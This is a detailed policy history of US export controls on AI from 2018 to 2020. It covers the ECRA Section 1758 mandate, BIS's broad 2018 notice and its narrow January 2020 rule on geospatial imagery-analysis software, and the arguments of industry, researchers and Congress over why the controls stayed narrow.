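# The US Commerce Department's move from a broad review of AI export controls to one narrow rule, 2018–2020

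## The 2018 law and the notice that put AI under review

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can go to foreign buyers or users. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. In November 2018 BIS asked the public which "emerging technologies" it should begin to control, and its list of candidates covered nearly the whole field of artificial intelligence. By January 2020 it had imposed one AI control, on a narrow kind of software for analysing satellite and aerial images. Whether this was a retreat depends on what Congress had ordered and what BIS had actually proposed.

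### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover, with some exclusions, every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. But an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

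BIS sorts items mainly through the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes an item, gives the reason for controlling it and carries an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Anything under the EAR that the list does not describe is classed as EAR99. An EAR99 item usually needs no licence, though it may need one for an embargoed country, a military use or a buyer the government has blacklisted. BIS also has a temporary class, the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012 to control unlisted items quickly while it considered permanent entries for them.

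Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) reported in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that about 97 percent of US trade by value was subject to the EAR in 2019. Just under 14 percent of exports were on the control list, and only 0.4 percent, worth $6.3 billion, required a licence.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, exporting includes sending goods, software or information abroad by any means. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat such a release, called a "deemed export", as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California shows controlled source code to one of its own Chinese engineers, it has exported that code to China. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page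 from the Stanford-run physics laboratory, counts reading a specification or discussing it as a release.

A large gap in the EAR matters a good deal for AI. With narrow exceptions, chiefly for encryption, published software and technology fall outside the regulations, and posting them on an open website counts as publishing. So do the results of "fundamental research" fall outside them, which the rules define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This exclusion depends on the intention to publish, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* extend it to work that no journal ever accepts. Once a company decides to keep its results proprietary, they come back under the rules. If two teams wrote much the same image-recognition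 code and only one published it, BIS could control only the code that was kept secret.

### What Congress ordered in Section 1758

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law on 13 August 2018. It gave BIS's controls a permanent legal basis, after years in which presidents had maintained them under emergency powers. Most of the act wrote existing practice into law, but Section 1758 drew the attention of technology companies because it required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that no list yet covered.

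Congress did not define "foundational" or "emerging." Hanke (2021), who had worked on the companion investment bill as a Senate staffer, explained the drafters' understanding of both terms in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. "Foundational" meant mature technologies that Commerce had already downgraded but in which US firms still held valuable know-how, such as older semiconductors. "Emerging" meant the cutting-edge work of startups and other small companies. The section does not name AI, but Fergusson and colleagues record that Edward Royce, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, cited it in April 2018 as something the bill would help keep from Beijing.

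The text, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, begins with identification. The president must set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. These agencies look for technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not already reach. They must draw on public information, classified intelligence, the government's reviews of foreign investments and the advice of BIS's outside technical committees. They must also take three things into account:

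- how far the technology is developing in foreign countries;
- what effect export controls may have on its development in the United States;
- how effective those controls would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries.

The agencies may still control something that foreign firms also make, but each of these factors makes a control harder to justify where other countries have comparable technology. The act's general statement of policy, which comes just before the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4812*, similarly describes unilateral controls (those the United States imposes alone) as generally less effective when an item is widely available abroad, and limits them to protecting specific US interests.

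The process must also include public notice and comment. In *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), the law firm Akin Gump read this as a guarantee that companies could comment before any new control took effect. The statute is a little looser, since it also lets Commerce use "interim controls", such as telling a particular exporter that it needs a licence.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. Commerce has wide discretion over how strict the controls are, but it must at least require a licence for any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under an arms embargo, so BIS could not control a technology under Section 1758 without requiring a licence for China, unless one of the section's exceptions applied. Several exceptions protect ordinary business. For example, Commerce need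 not require a licence when a company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers, or contributes to an industry standard.

The State Department must then propose controls on each identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime, usually the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. If the regime has not adopted a proposed control within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it unilaterally. Commerce must report on this work at least every 180 days to Congress and to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks.

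Akin Gump read the 2018 law as giving BIS no new power. BIS could already impose unilateral controls, and the 0Y521 series already gave it a procedure with a three-year limit. Congress added an obligation to use that power and standards for doing so.

### Why the list also governs foreign investment

The export control law mentions CFIUS because Section 1758 grew out of a debate about the committee. Until 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a US business. Senator John Cornyn's reform bill, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), targeted two kinds of deals that fell outside that limit: joint ventures abroad in which US companies shared know-how with Chinese partners, and Chinese investors' purchases of minority stakes in American startups. A Pentagon unit, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, reported in January 2018 that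 Chinese investors had taken part in 10 to 16 percent of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017, and that AI was among the technologies they favoured.

Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, described two camps to a House subcommittee that April. One wanted CFIUS to review most inbound and outbound investments, because the government could not know in advance which novel technologies would matter. The other thought the government should first "do the hard work of identifying the specific technologies of concern" (Wolf, 2018, *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process*). Wolf sided with the second camp. Akin Gump, where Wolf was by then a partner, later argued that CFIUS review of joint ventures would have burdened many harmless deals and still let a company send the same technology abroad through a simple sale.

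The second camp won on joint ventures. In May 2018 a draft amendment in the Senate Banking Committee replaced CFIUS review of these outbound transfers with an export control process for emerging and foundational technologies, according to Covington's *CFIUS Developments Senate Banking Committee Releases Draft Managers Amendment to FIRRMA* (2018). Hanke attributes the change to successful lobbying by companies with large operations in China, which preferred to deal with a Commerce Department they found less worried about technology flows. Hanke and Wolf agree on what happened, but neither is a neutral witness on motive, because Hanke had helped write the rejected provision and Wolf had spent years running the export control system.

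The final law kept review of minority stakes but made BIS's list help determine which ones CFIUS could review. On technology grounds, CFIUS may review a non-controlling investment only if the US company works with a "critical technology". The Senate's version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS add technologies to that category itself. House negotiators removed this power in the final talks and left the decision with the Commerce-led process. The definition now in force, in the eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies*, therefore covers munitions, nuclear items and various goods already on the control list, and ends with technologies controlled under Section 1758.

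If BIS lists an AI startup's technology, the company needs a licence to send it to China, and CFIUS can review a foreign investor's small stake if it comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets. Neither applies if BIS does not list the technology and no other control covers it, though CFIUS can still review a purchase of the whole company, or a stake in one that holds sensitive personal data or runs critical infrastructure. The Department of the Treasury's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) required investors to declare certain stakes in critical-technology businesses from 10 November, nine days before BIS published its notice.

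### The notice of November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 19 November. In about a page and a half, it names 14 categories: biotechnology; AI and machine learning; positioning, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing; robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance. *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, found these categories largely consistent with the technologies in the Pentagon unit's report on Chinese investment.

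BIS divided the AI category into 11 parts, most of them with examples:

- neural networks and deep learning (brain modelling, time series prediction, classification)
- evolution and genetic computation (genetic algorithms, genetic programming)
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision (object recognition, image understanding)
- expert systems (decision support systems, teaching systems)
- speech and audio processing (speech recognition and production)
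- natural language processing (machine translation)
- planning (scheduling, game playing)
- audio and video manipulation (voice cloning, deepfakes)
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

This list resembles the table of contents of an AI textbook, with hardware added at the end. It doesn't separate military from civilian uses, or advanced systems from old ones. Machine translation includes the browser feature that turns a French page into English, speech recognition includes dictation on a phone, and game playing includes the computer opponent in a chess app.

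A control written in those words would have mainly restricted the technology behind the chess app. People in Shanghai might still have been able to buy the app itself, because of the exception for finished products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technologies* page explains that "technology" in export law means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A company would have needed a licence to send its unpublished translation methods to a laboratory in China, and another to let a Chinese citizen work on them at its American headquarters. In 2018 most such work needed neither licence. The technologies in the notice were under low-level controls at most, which ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Department Requests Public Comments for Emerging Technologies’ Export Controls* described as EAR99 status and anti-terrorism controls.

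But the document was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that an agency may issue before drafting a rule, and in it BIS proposed neither that control nor any other. (Akin Gump had predicted this form in September. Fergusson and colleagues later called it a "Notice of Proposed Rulemaking", which is the next step and one BIS had not taken.) The notice contained no draft ECCN, licence requirement or list of destinations. BIS called the categories "representative" and said it wanted to find out whether they included "specific emerging technologies" that mattered to national security and that it could control effectively without harming US leadership in science and industry. BIS also said it did not wish to extend its jurisdiction to things outside the EAR, such as fundamental research. It planned a separate notice for foundational technologies.

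BIS asked for help with seven matters: how to define emerging technology, what criteria to use for identifying specific technologies, which sources to consult, what other categories to examine, how far the technologies had developed in the United States and abroad, how controls would affect US technological leadership, and any other approach, including how mature a technology should be before it warranted control. Two of these closely match the first two statutory factors. BIS did not ask directly about the third, whether a control would work, although it listed that factor earlier in the notice.

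Companies still had good reason to take the list seriously. BIS wrote that it expected the process to lead to proposed rules for new ECCNs, and a firm whose main product was among the examples could not know which examples would end up in a rule. The notice is best read as committing BIS to look across all of AI for things to control, but not to control anything in particular.

The Bureau of Industry and Security first gave the public one month to comment, until 19 December 2018. After requests for more time, its second *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) extended the deadline on 14 December to 10 January 2019.

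## The January 2020 rule on geospatial imagery software

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its first AI software on the Commerce Control List on 6 January 2020, almost a year after comments on the 2018 notice closed. Its rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), created entry ECCN 0D521 No. 1 and took effect the same day. The entry covers software that trains a computer to find chosen objects, such as vehicles or houses, in pictures of the ground.

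BIS gave only the general test for this type of control, which is that an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. It did not describe the threat it had in mind. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave a more specific explanation in Reuters' *U.S. Government Limits Exports of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020). He said that drones and satellites could use such software to identify targets automatically, and that the government wanted to stop American companies from helping China's military in this way.

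### What the entry covers

The entry applies to software "specially designed" to train one kind of AI, a deep convolutional neural network, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds automatically. A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image to pick out edges, textures and shapes, and a "deep" one does this in many layers. A point cloud is a set of measured points in space, such as the data from a laser scanner on an aircraft.

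The software must also have all four of these features:

1. It has a graphical user interface in which the user marks objects in the imagery. This produces "positive" samples (pictures of trucks, say) and "negative" samples (pictures of other things).
2. It normalises the positive samples for scale, colour and rotation. In other words, it resizes the truck pictures, evens out their colours and turns them to face the same way, which leaves the network with less irrelevant variation to learn.
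3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network on the samples to detect trucks.
4. It uses the trained network to find trucks in imagery by matching the "rotational pattern" of the samples with that of objects in the imagery. BIS did not explain this phrase. It presumably means recognising a truck whichever way the truck is pointing, a common problem in pictures taken from above.

According to the law firm WSGR, a product with only three of the features is probably outside the entry. But WSGR warned that separate pieces of software with all four features between them would likely be controlled when they work together, so a company could not count on avoiding the control by selling the labelling tool and the training tool separately.

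The table below illustrates how the entry would apply to three invented products. It assumes that the first product's matching method is what BIS meant by feature 4.

| | Labelling-and-training tool for satellite images | General open-source training library | Finished truck detector, no training function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially designed for training on geospatial imagery | Yes | No | No |
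| 1. Marking samples in a graphical interface | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Normalising the positive samples | Yes | Only if the user programs it | No |
| 3. Training the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Finding objects by rotational pattern | Yes | Only if the user programs it | Possibly |
| Licence needed under 0D521 | Yes, except for Canada | No | No |

The library would not be controlled even if it had every feature in the entry, because published software falls outside the EAR. More surprisingly, the tool needs a licence under this entry but the finished detector does not, even though the detector would be more immediately useful to an army that wanted to find trucks. One possible reason is that a detector finds only what its maker trained it to find, while the owner of the tool can train new detectors for new targets.

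The description covers only tools that train "convolutional" networks, so it excludes those that train other kinds, such as transformers, which soon rivalled convolutional networks at recognising images. It also requires a "graphical user interface", which excludes programs that do the same work through typed commands.

Dave Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, thought the first three features described almost any work in machine learning and only the fourth was special. In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Aitel also objected that the entry had no numerical threshold like those that let chip exporters see at once whether a product is controlled, and that the same code would escape control if its maker built it for medical scans or 3-D games. If Aitel was right about the first three features, the control's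 technical boundary depended mostly on the fourth, which is also the hardest to understand.

### Licences and foreign employees

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, so the rule covered sales to Britain and Japan as well as China. BIS reviewed applications case by case. According to White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control*, the test was whether an export could help any country's military in a way that would upset the balance of power in its region. The only licence exception (a standing permission to export without applying) was for shipments made by or consigned to US government agencies.

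The rule also affected hiring inside the United States. Wolf, Emme and Monjay explained in *A Look At New Limits On Geospatial Imagery Software Exports* that showing the source code to a foreign employee now required a licence, unless the employee was Canadian, held a green card or had certain kinds of protected status such as asylum. The requirement applied even to an engineer on a work visa who had written the code. Showing a foreign employee the object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, did not require a licence.

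But the entry covered only software, not "technology", the know-how behind it. Under this rule, a company in California could explain its training methods to a Chinese engineer without a licence, as long as it did not share the source code.

### The complaints about undefined terms

BIS defined "point cloud" in a technical note but did not define the entry's other terms for imagery or AI. Wolf and colleagues pointed out that "geospatial" might cover only pictures from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or it might also cover laser scans from cars, crop monitoring, security cameras on buildings, or a panoramic phone video with GPS data attached. They suggested that if "rotational pattern" meant comparing images of the same object from different angles, commenters should tell BIS whether most image-recognition programs already did that.

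In *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, SPIE, the professional society for optics and photonics, listed four undefined terms in the rule: "geospatial imagery", "deep convolutional neural network", "rotational normalization" and "rotational pattern". SPIE thought BIS had probably meant aerial imagery only, but wanted BIS to state this in the text because later officials might apply the terms to road-mapping software or to the systems self-driving cars use to locate themselves. The Internet Association (2020), a trade group, went further and told BIS that the rule covered widely available applications with no connection to national security.

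Both groups represented people who stood to lose sales, but Wolf and colleagues, who expected general arguments against AI controls to fail, also thought the entry "could be quite broad" depending on its definitions. A broad definition of "geospatial" would have covered more kinds of images, but the entry would still have applied only to products with all four features.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the rule until 6 March 2020 but did not change its description of the software. The same wording still appeared in January 2025 in the bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table that lists the software.

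### The 0Y521 route

BIS issued the rule under the 0Y521 series, its temporary class for unlisted items. The "Y" is a placeholder for the type of item, and in 0D521 the "D" means software. The "5" marks a unilateral control, and the "21" comes from Category XXI, a miscellaneous class on the State Department's munitions list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) set up the series with listings that last one year. Commerce adds an item with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments. During the year, the government should either propose a control to the relevant multilateral regime or choose a different classification. BIS can extend the listing for a second and a third year, but only if the United States has submitted its proposal. For any further extension, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads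 BIS, must determine that it is in the interests of national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every extension in the Federal Register. If BIS takes no action, the listing expires and the item becomes EAR99. The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* shows the same procedure still in force in June 2026.

Exporters cannot appeal a listing. When BIS proposed the series in 2011, some commenters complained that three years was too long for a temporary control. BIS instead loosened the limit, saying that negotiations with other governments might occasionally take longer. But it also promised a "fairly high threshold" for listing anything.

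Wolf, who was at Commerce when BIS created the series, explained with colleagues that candidates usually emerge when a company asks for a formal ruling on how to classify its product and officials discover that no entry covers something they consider sensitive. This would explain why 0D521 reads so much like the description of a single product, though BIS did not say how it found this software.

### Whether it was an "emerging technology" control

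White & Case called the rule the first "emerging technology" control, and Reuters reported it as the first measure Commerce had completed under the 2018 law. Wolf and colleagues disagreed, writing that BIS was still studying AI under Section 1758 and that the rule was a separate control under the older 0Y521 procedure.

The text of the January 2020 rule supports Wolf and colleagues' view. BIS cited ECRA as its general authority but did not mention Section 1758 or call the software an emerging technology. It also issued the rule without first seeking comments on a proposed version, though it had asked for comments on AI in general in 2018. Wolf and colleagues did not know why BIS had chosen this route. They suspected that officials believed Section 1758 required them to publish a proposed rule first and wanted to impose the control immediately.

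Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the control differently. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) called the software "an emerging technology" and said the earlier actions were "consistent with" Section 1758. This is close to White & Case's view, although an action can be consistent with a law without being taken under it.

Foreign stakes in companies that made the software were open to CFIUS review with or without the "emerging technology" label. White & Case warned that CFIUS could now review these stakes because emerging technologies count as "critical technologies". But the CFIUS definition of critical technologies also includes listed items that BIS controls for regional stability, and BIS controlled this software for that reason.

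If Wolf and colleagues were right, BIS used a faster route to deal with one urgent item while its wider review of AI stayed open, so the January 2020 rule was not a retreat from the broad review begun in 2018. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether a broad AI control would follow.

### How the control lapsed

The United States sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2020, within the control's first year. Wassenaar did not convene that year because of the pandemic, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), which extended the control to 6 January 2022. BIS then extended it to 6 January 2023 because Wassenaar's limited meetings in 2021 had not allowed enough discussion of the proposal. The pandemic may not fully explain the delay, since Wassenaar agreed in 2021 to control several other technologies, including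 design software for an advanced type of transistor.

The control appears to have ended on 6 January 2023. A third extension would have needed a published finding by the Under Secretary, and BIS's table of 0Y521 items lists no amendment after January 2022. CustomsMobile's copy of the table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, showed no change when checked in June 2026. Under the 0Y521 procedure, the software therefore became EAR99. There is no sign that Wassenaar adopted the proposal. If it had, BIS would normally have written a permanent entry for the software and removed it from the temporary table.

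The control has lapsed, although its entry remains in the table. The same table also still lists an epoxy designed to hide components from X-ray imaging, with an expiry date of November 2016.

### The rest of the first batch

The imagery software was one of six items that Commerce was working on in late 2019. Alper (2019), in *U.S. initial crackdown on advanced tech exports appears more restrained than feared*, described for Reuters an internal status update that listed five forthcoming rules. They covered:

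- refrigerators that keep parts of some quantum computers cold
- 3-D printing for explosives
- gate-all-around transistors, a design for newer and faster chips
- chemicals used to make Novichok, a Russian nerve agent
- single-use chambers for chemical reactions

Commerce planned to propose all five rules to international bodies before they took effect, which meant waiting until at least mid-2021. Alper's account of the document did not list the sixth rule, on AI, with these five. A source told Alper that the AI rule would take effect in the United States without a comment period. BIS did take comments, but only once the rule was in force. The rule's text is dated 17 December 2019, the day Alper's report appeared.

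Wolf told Alper that the five rules looked "narrowly tailored" from their titles. The AI rule was narrow too, but it was the only one of the six on which the government planned to act alone and at once. This suggests that BIS had not become especially timid about AI.

BIS next added precursor chemicals and single-use chambers to the control list in June 2020, after the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, had agreed to them. It controlled design software for the transistors in August 2022, following the Wassenaar decision of the previous year, but did not control the know-how for developing and producing the chips until it issued a much larger rule in September 2024.

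That rule also added the quantum items, including cryogenic cooling systems. BIS (2024) wrote that the relevant multilateral regime had still not adopted these controls. BIS had developed them with a smaller group of countries, and it let exporters ship without a licence to those that had imposed equivalent controls. It would review applications for China under a presumption of denial, which is stricter than the case-by-case review it had applied to the imagery software.

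The 3-D printing control that Commerce was drafting in 2019 is probably not the additive manufacturing control in the 2024 rule. The status update referred to explosives, but Hawkins (2024), in *The U.S. will impose new export controls on quantum computing*, described the 2024 control as covering components and software related to metals and metal alloys.

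## Why the controls stayed narrow

BIS did not explain in its January 2020 rule why it had controlled only one kind of AI software. The public comments on the 2018 notice show what BIS was told before it decided, but not how the comments affected its decision. Officials, former officials and critics addressed the reasons more directly in testimony. But most of them had a record to defend or attack, and Commerce did not give its fullest account until September 2021, twenty months after the rule.

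### What the commenters argued

BIS received 246 responses to the notice (Rafaelof 2021, *Unfinished Business*), and many of them warned against broad rules (Schwarber 2019, *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*).

One complaint was that the categories were too vague to regulate. Associations representing all the major US research universities asked BIS to tie its definition of "emerging technologies" to specific national security concerns, and to aim controls at particular countries where it could. The Internet Association (2019), whose members included Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, drafted its own definition, which would have covered only technologies needed to develop items that gave the United States an identifiable military advantage, and only if no foreign country had them. This would have limited controls more than the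 2018 law did, since a single foreign producer could have ruled out a control.

Other commenters objected that much of the AI on the list was old and widely available. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a Washington think tank, pointed out that companies had used expert systems since the 1980s and that research on natural language processing began in the 1950s. It asked BIS to exclude AI and machine learning altogether. IBM was more moderate. According to Schwarber, it called for controls on a "narrow list" of emerging technologies and wanted BIS to concentrate on specific, non-commercial applications. IBM's position is easier to defend, because an old field can still produce new technology that isn't widely available. Machine translation dates from the 1950s, but a company's unpublished translation method in 2018 could still have been years ahead of its rivals'.

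In its *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls would waste an American advantage in open-source software. Developers around the world built their AI with free US libraries such as TensorFlow and Keras, or on US cloud services. R Street described this as a kind of soft power, since the platforms carried American assumptions about privacy and surveillance. Published libraries were already outside the EAR, so a control would have affected them only indirectly, for example by limiting which foreign engineers could work on unreleased versions.

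The deemed export rule also drew objections. The National Venture Capital Association told BIS that licences for foreign employees would be "a tremendous burden for small, high-growth startups", which often recruit abroad. The Internet Association added that a licence requirement often amounts to a ban, because hiring and research move faster than licensing. It asked BIS to exempt all transfers within a company, including to foreign employees. The exemption would have removed most of the rule's effect on large technology companies, which is presumably why they wanted it and why BIS did not agree.

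Commenters warned that controls imposed by the United States alone would shift sales to foreign rivals. The Center for Data Innovation argued that American companies would then have less money for research. The Internet Association opposed any unilateral controls, and cited US restrictions on commercial satellites in the late 1990s as a warning.

BIS had done its own study of the satellite case. Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of BIS, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2021 that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. In between, the United States had begun to treat commercial satellites as munitions, while other countries kept them under looser dual-use controls. The fall may have had other causes, but companies told BIS that foreign customers were avoiding American parts. AI differed from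 satellites in that US companies, according to R Street, had a "significant lead" in AI platforms, and the larger that lead was, the harder it would have been for foreign rivals to replace them.

### Georgetown's advice: control the machines that make chips

Jason Matheny (2019), director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote to BIS on 10 January 2019, the last day for comments. He recommended that BIS control AI software only in rare cases, hold off on controlling AI chips, and control the equipment used to make them. His advice on software was similar to the companies', although CSET is a research centre with no AI products to sell.

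Matheny expected controls on software to harm the United States in several ways. Industry paid for most American AI research out of its profits, and more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. Many leading researchers were also committed to sharing their results and code, so restrictions would damage the government's already fragile relations with them. The controls would probably not stop the software from spreading, since it is easy to copy or steal.

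Matheny also doubted that anyone could write a workable definition of AI. BIS would have had to list the algorithms, model architectures, trained parameters and datasets that make up AI. If it used a vague term instead, careful researchers would share less than the law allowed and reckless ones would exploit the ambiguity. Matheny proposed narrow exceptions concerning human rights: AI products designed for police and intelligence agencies, components of censorship tools, and biometric technology for mass surveillance.

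Matheny feared that a ban on chip exports would lead China to learn to make its own. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, China used a locally designed chip instead. Less than 18 months later, TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and China's chip industry gained the money and the experience.

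Chip-making equipment was different because China could not easily replace it. US companies made 47 percent of the world's supply, Japanese companies 30 percent and Dutch companies over 17 percent. One set of the latest lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, cost about $120 million. The machines are also large and fragile, so they are much harder to steal than code. Some controls on them already existed and had not led China to produce substitutes.

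In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn developed CSET's case a year later. Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop, and the trained systems built with it to the specialised tools made there. Flynn thought controlling the general-purpose software would be futile, because US companies gave it away and wanted everyone to use it. The trained systems were more suitable for control, since their makers sold them and already had reason to prevent copying, but Flynn thought existing rules could cover them. The argument depended on each trained system being able to do only one narrow task, which was no longer true of later general-purpose models.

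Flynn was also more specific about the order of hardware controls, arguing that China would respond to restrictions on chips by investing in making its own, unless the United States restricted chipmaking equipment first. China would then be unable to make the chips, and controls on them might work. The TaihuLight case fitted this argument, because China may have made the substitute chips with imported equipment.

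The software in the January 2020 rule falls between Flynn's two categories because it served a single purpose but let its users train new detectors.

CSET had no sales at stake and also opposed broad software controls, but that doesn't mean BIS followed its advice. Flynn's brief appeared a month after the rule, too late to affect it. And none of the six items Commerce was preparing in late 2019 was chip-making equipment, which Matheny had most wanted BIS to control.

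### Complaints from Congress and Commerce's reply

In July 2019, six months before the rule, Senate Banking Committee chairman Mike Crapo opened a hearing by calling BIS "very unlikely to designate all artificial intelligence technology", according to the committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). Senator Jon Tester complained that no one from the administration was testifying. The senators instead heard about BIS's plans from Nova Daly, a former Treasury official working at a law firm, who said BIS had promised throughout to focus on "choke points" and avoid blanket controls.

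Eric Hirschhorn, who had run BIS under President Obama, gave the senators a legal reason for narrow rules. Exporters can go to prison for breaking export controls, so BIS has to specify exactly what a rule forbids. It could not just ban sending "advanced materials technology" to China. It would have to name particular applications and technical limits, which might not exist yet for a new technology. Hirschhorn thought the government should watch emerging technologies and control military applications once they took shape, preferably with allies.

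Ben Buchanan of CSET argued that machine learning needs algorithms, data and computing power, and that only computing power depends on physical goods that officials can track. He called government efforts to control code exports "usually futile", though he allowed that controls might have some use for the most powerful algorithms.

Other members of Congress were growing impatient with Commerce's pace. In December 2019 Senator Tom Cotton accused the department of a "lack of political will" and said that "bureaucrats and industry shills" were wasting time while China bought sensitive technology. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, also urged the department to hurry, Alper reported in *U.S. Finalizing Rules to Limit Sensitive Tech Exports to China, Others*. The article does not report either senator asking for a control on all of AI.

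The harshest criticism came in June 2021 from Rafaelof, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rafaelof wrote that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities" because it had still not finished its lists of emerging and foundational technologies. A disclaimer in the staff report said that the Commission did not necessarily endorse it. But in November 2021 the Commission itself recommended moving the job of identifying these technologies out of Commerce. According to Cotoia, a compliance consultant, the proposal was for Congress to create a group within the Executive Office of the President, chaired by the defense secretary, to identify the most sensitive technologies.

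Rafaelof argued that the missing lists also weakened CFIUS, which may have to find risky deals itself if no listing obliges investors to report them. Rafaelof cited CSET research showing that US AI startups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. That figure includes investment from friendly countries, and Rafaelof acknowledged that nobody knew how many deals CFIUS should have reviewed.

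One of Rafaelof's examples also showed that CFIUS could act without a listing. In May 2020, CFIUS stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not finished defining which robotics to control. The harm from the missing lists came from deals that CFIUS never noticed, and it is hard to measure.

Pelter answered the criticism before the Commission on 8 September 2021. Pelter said the law called only for additions to the existing Commerce Control List, not for a separate list. BIS had added 37 emerging technologies since 2018, and multilateral groups had adopted 36. Pelter did not name the exception, but it was almost certainly the imagery software. Some of the other 36 had little to do with Section 1758. Hirschhorn had told the Senate that the May 2019 controls, which Pelter counted, did not strictly come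 under the new procedure because the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed to them.

Pelter also gave three reasons for going slowly: it was hard to identify which technologies were essential to national security while their direction was unclear, other countries often had the same technology, and China was a "near-peer competitor" in many areas. In reply to questions, Pelter said "I take your criticism to heart", but according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Can Look to Speed Up Emerging, Foundational Tech Effort* (2021), BIS would not give up on multilateral controls just to publish rules faster.

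Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, testified at the same hearing. He was less willing to defend the delay and left it to officials to explain, but he thought the critics lacked a standard for judging it. Experts can take a missile apart and list the components that matter. Doing this with AI is "massively harder" because it consists largely of know-how that people around the world exchange every day. Congress had also left "national security" undefined, and no administration had said what it meant for commercial technologies with no obvious military use. Wolf argued that until one did, nobody could know whether BIS was moving too slowly or too fast.

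### Comparing the explanations

The only evidence in the record that companies talked BIS out of broad controls is the timing. They objected in January 2019, and a narrow rule followed a year later. Pelter said that BIS had asked for comments, but did not say that they had changed any decision. BIS's notice had also asked about "specific emerging technologies", so it was already looking for narrow targets before anyone commented.

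The rule also gave companies little else that they had asked for, as a comparison with the Internet Association's requests shows.

| Internet Association's request, January 2019 | BIS's rule, January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Narrow, precise controls | One entry, limited by four features |
| A proposed rule with at least 90 days for comment | In force at once, with comments afterwards |
| No unilateral controls | A unilateral control |
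| No licences for sharing technology with a company's own foreign employees | A licence to show source code to many of them |
| Technical definitions with the rule | Only "point cloud" defined |
| Consider limiting licences to embargoed countries | A licence for everywhere except Canada |

This doesn't rule out industry influence. The first request probably mattered most to the companies, since a narrow control affects few products whatever its other terms. Companies can also lobby in private, and they may have had their greatest effect in 2018. According to Hanke, they persuaded senators that year to replace CFIUS review of joint ventures with the export control process.

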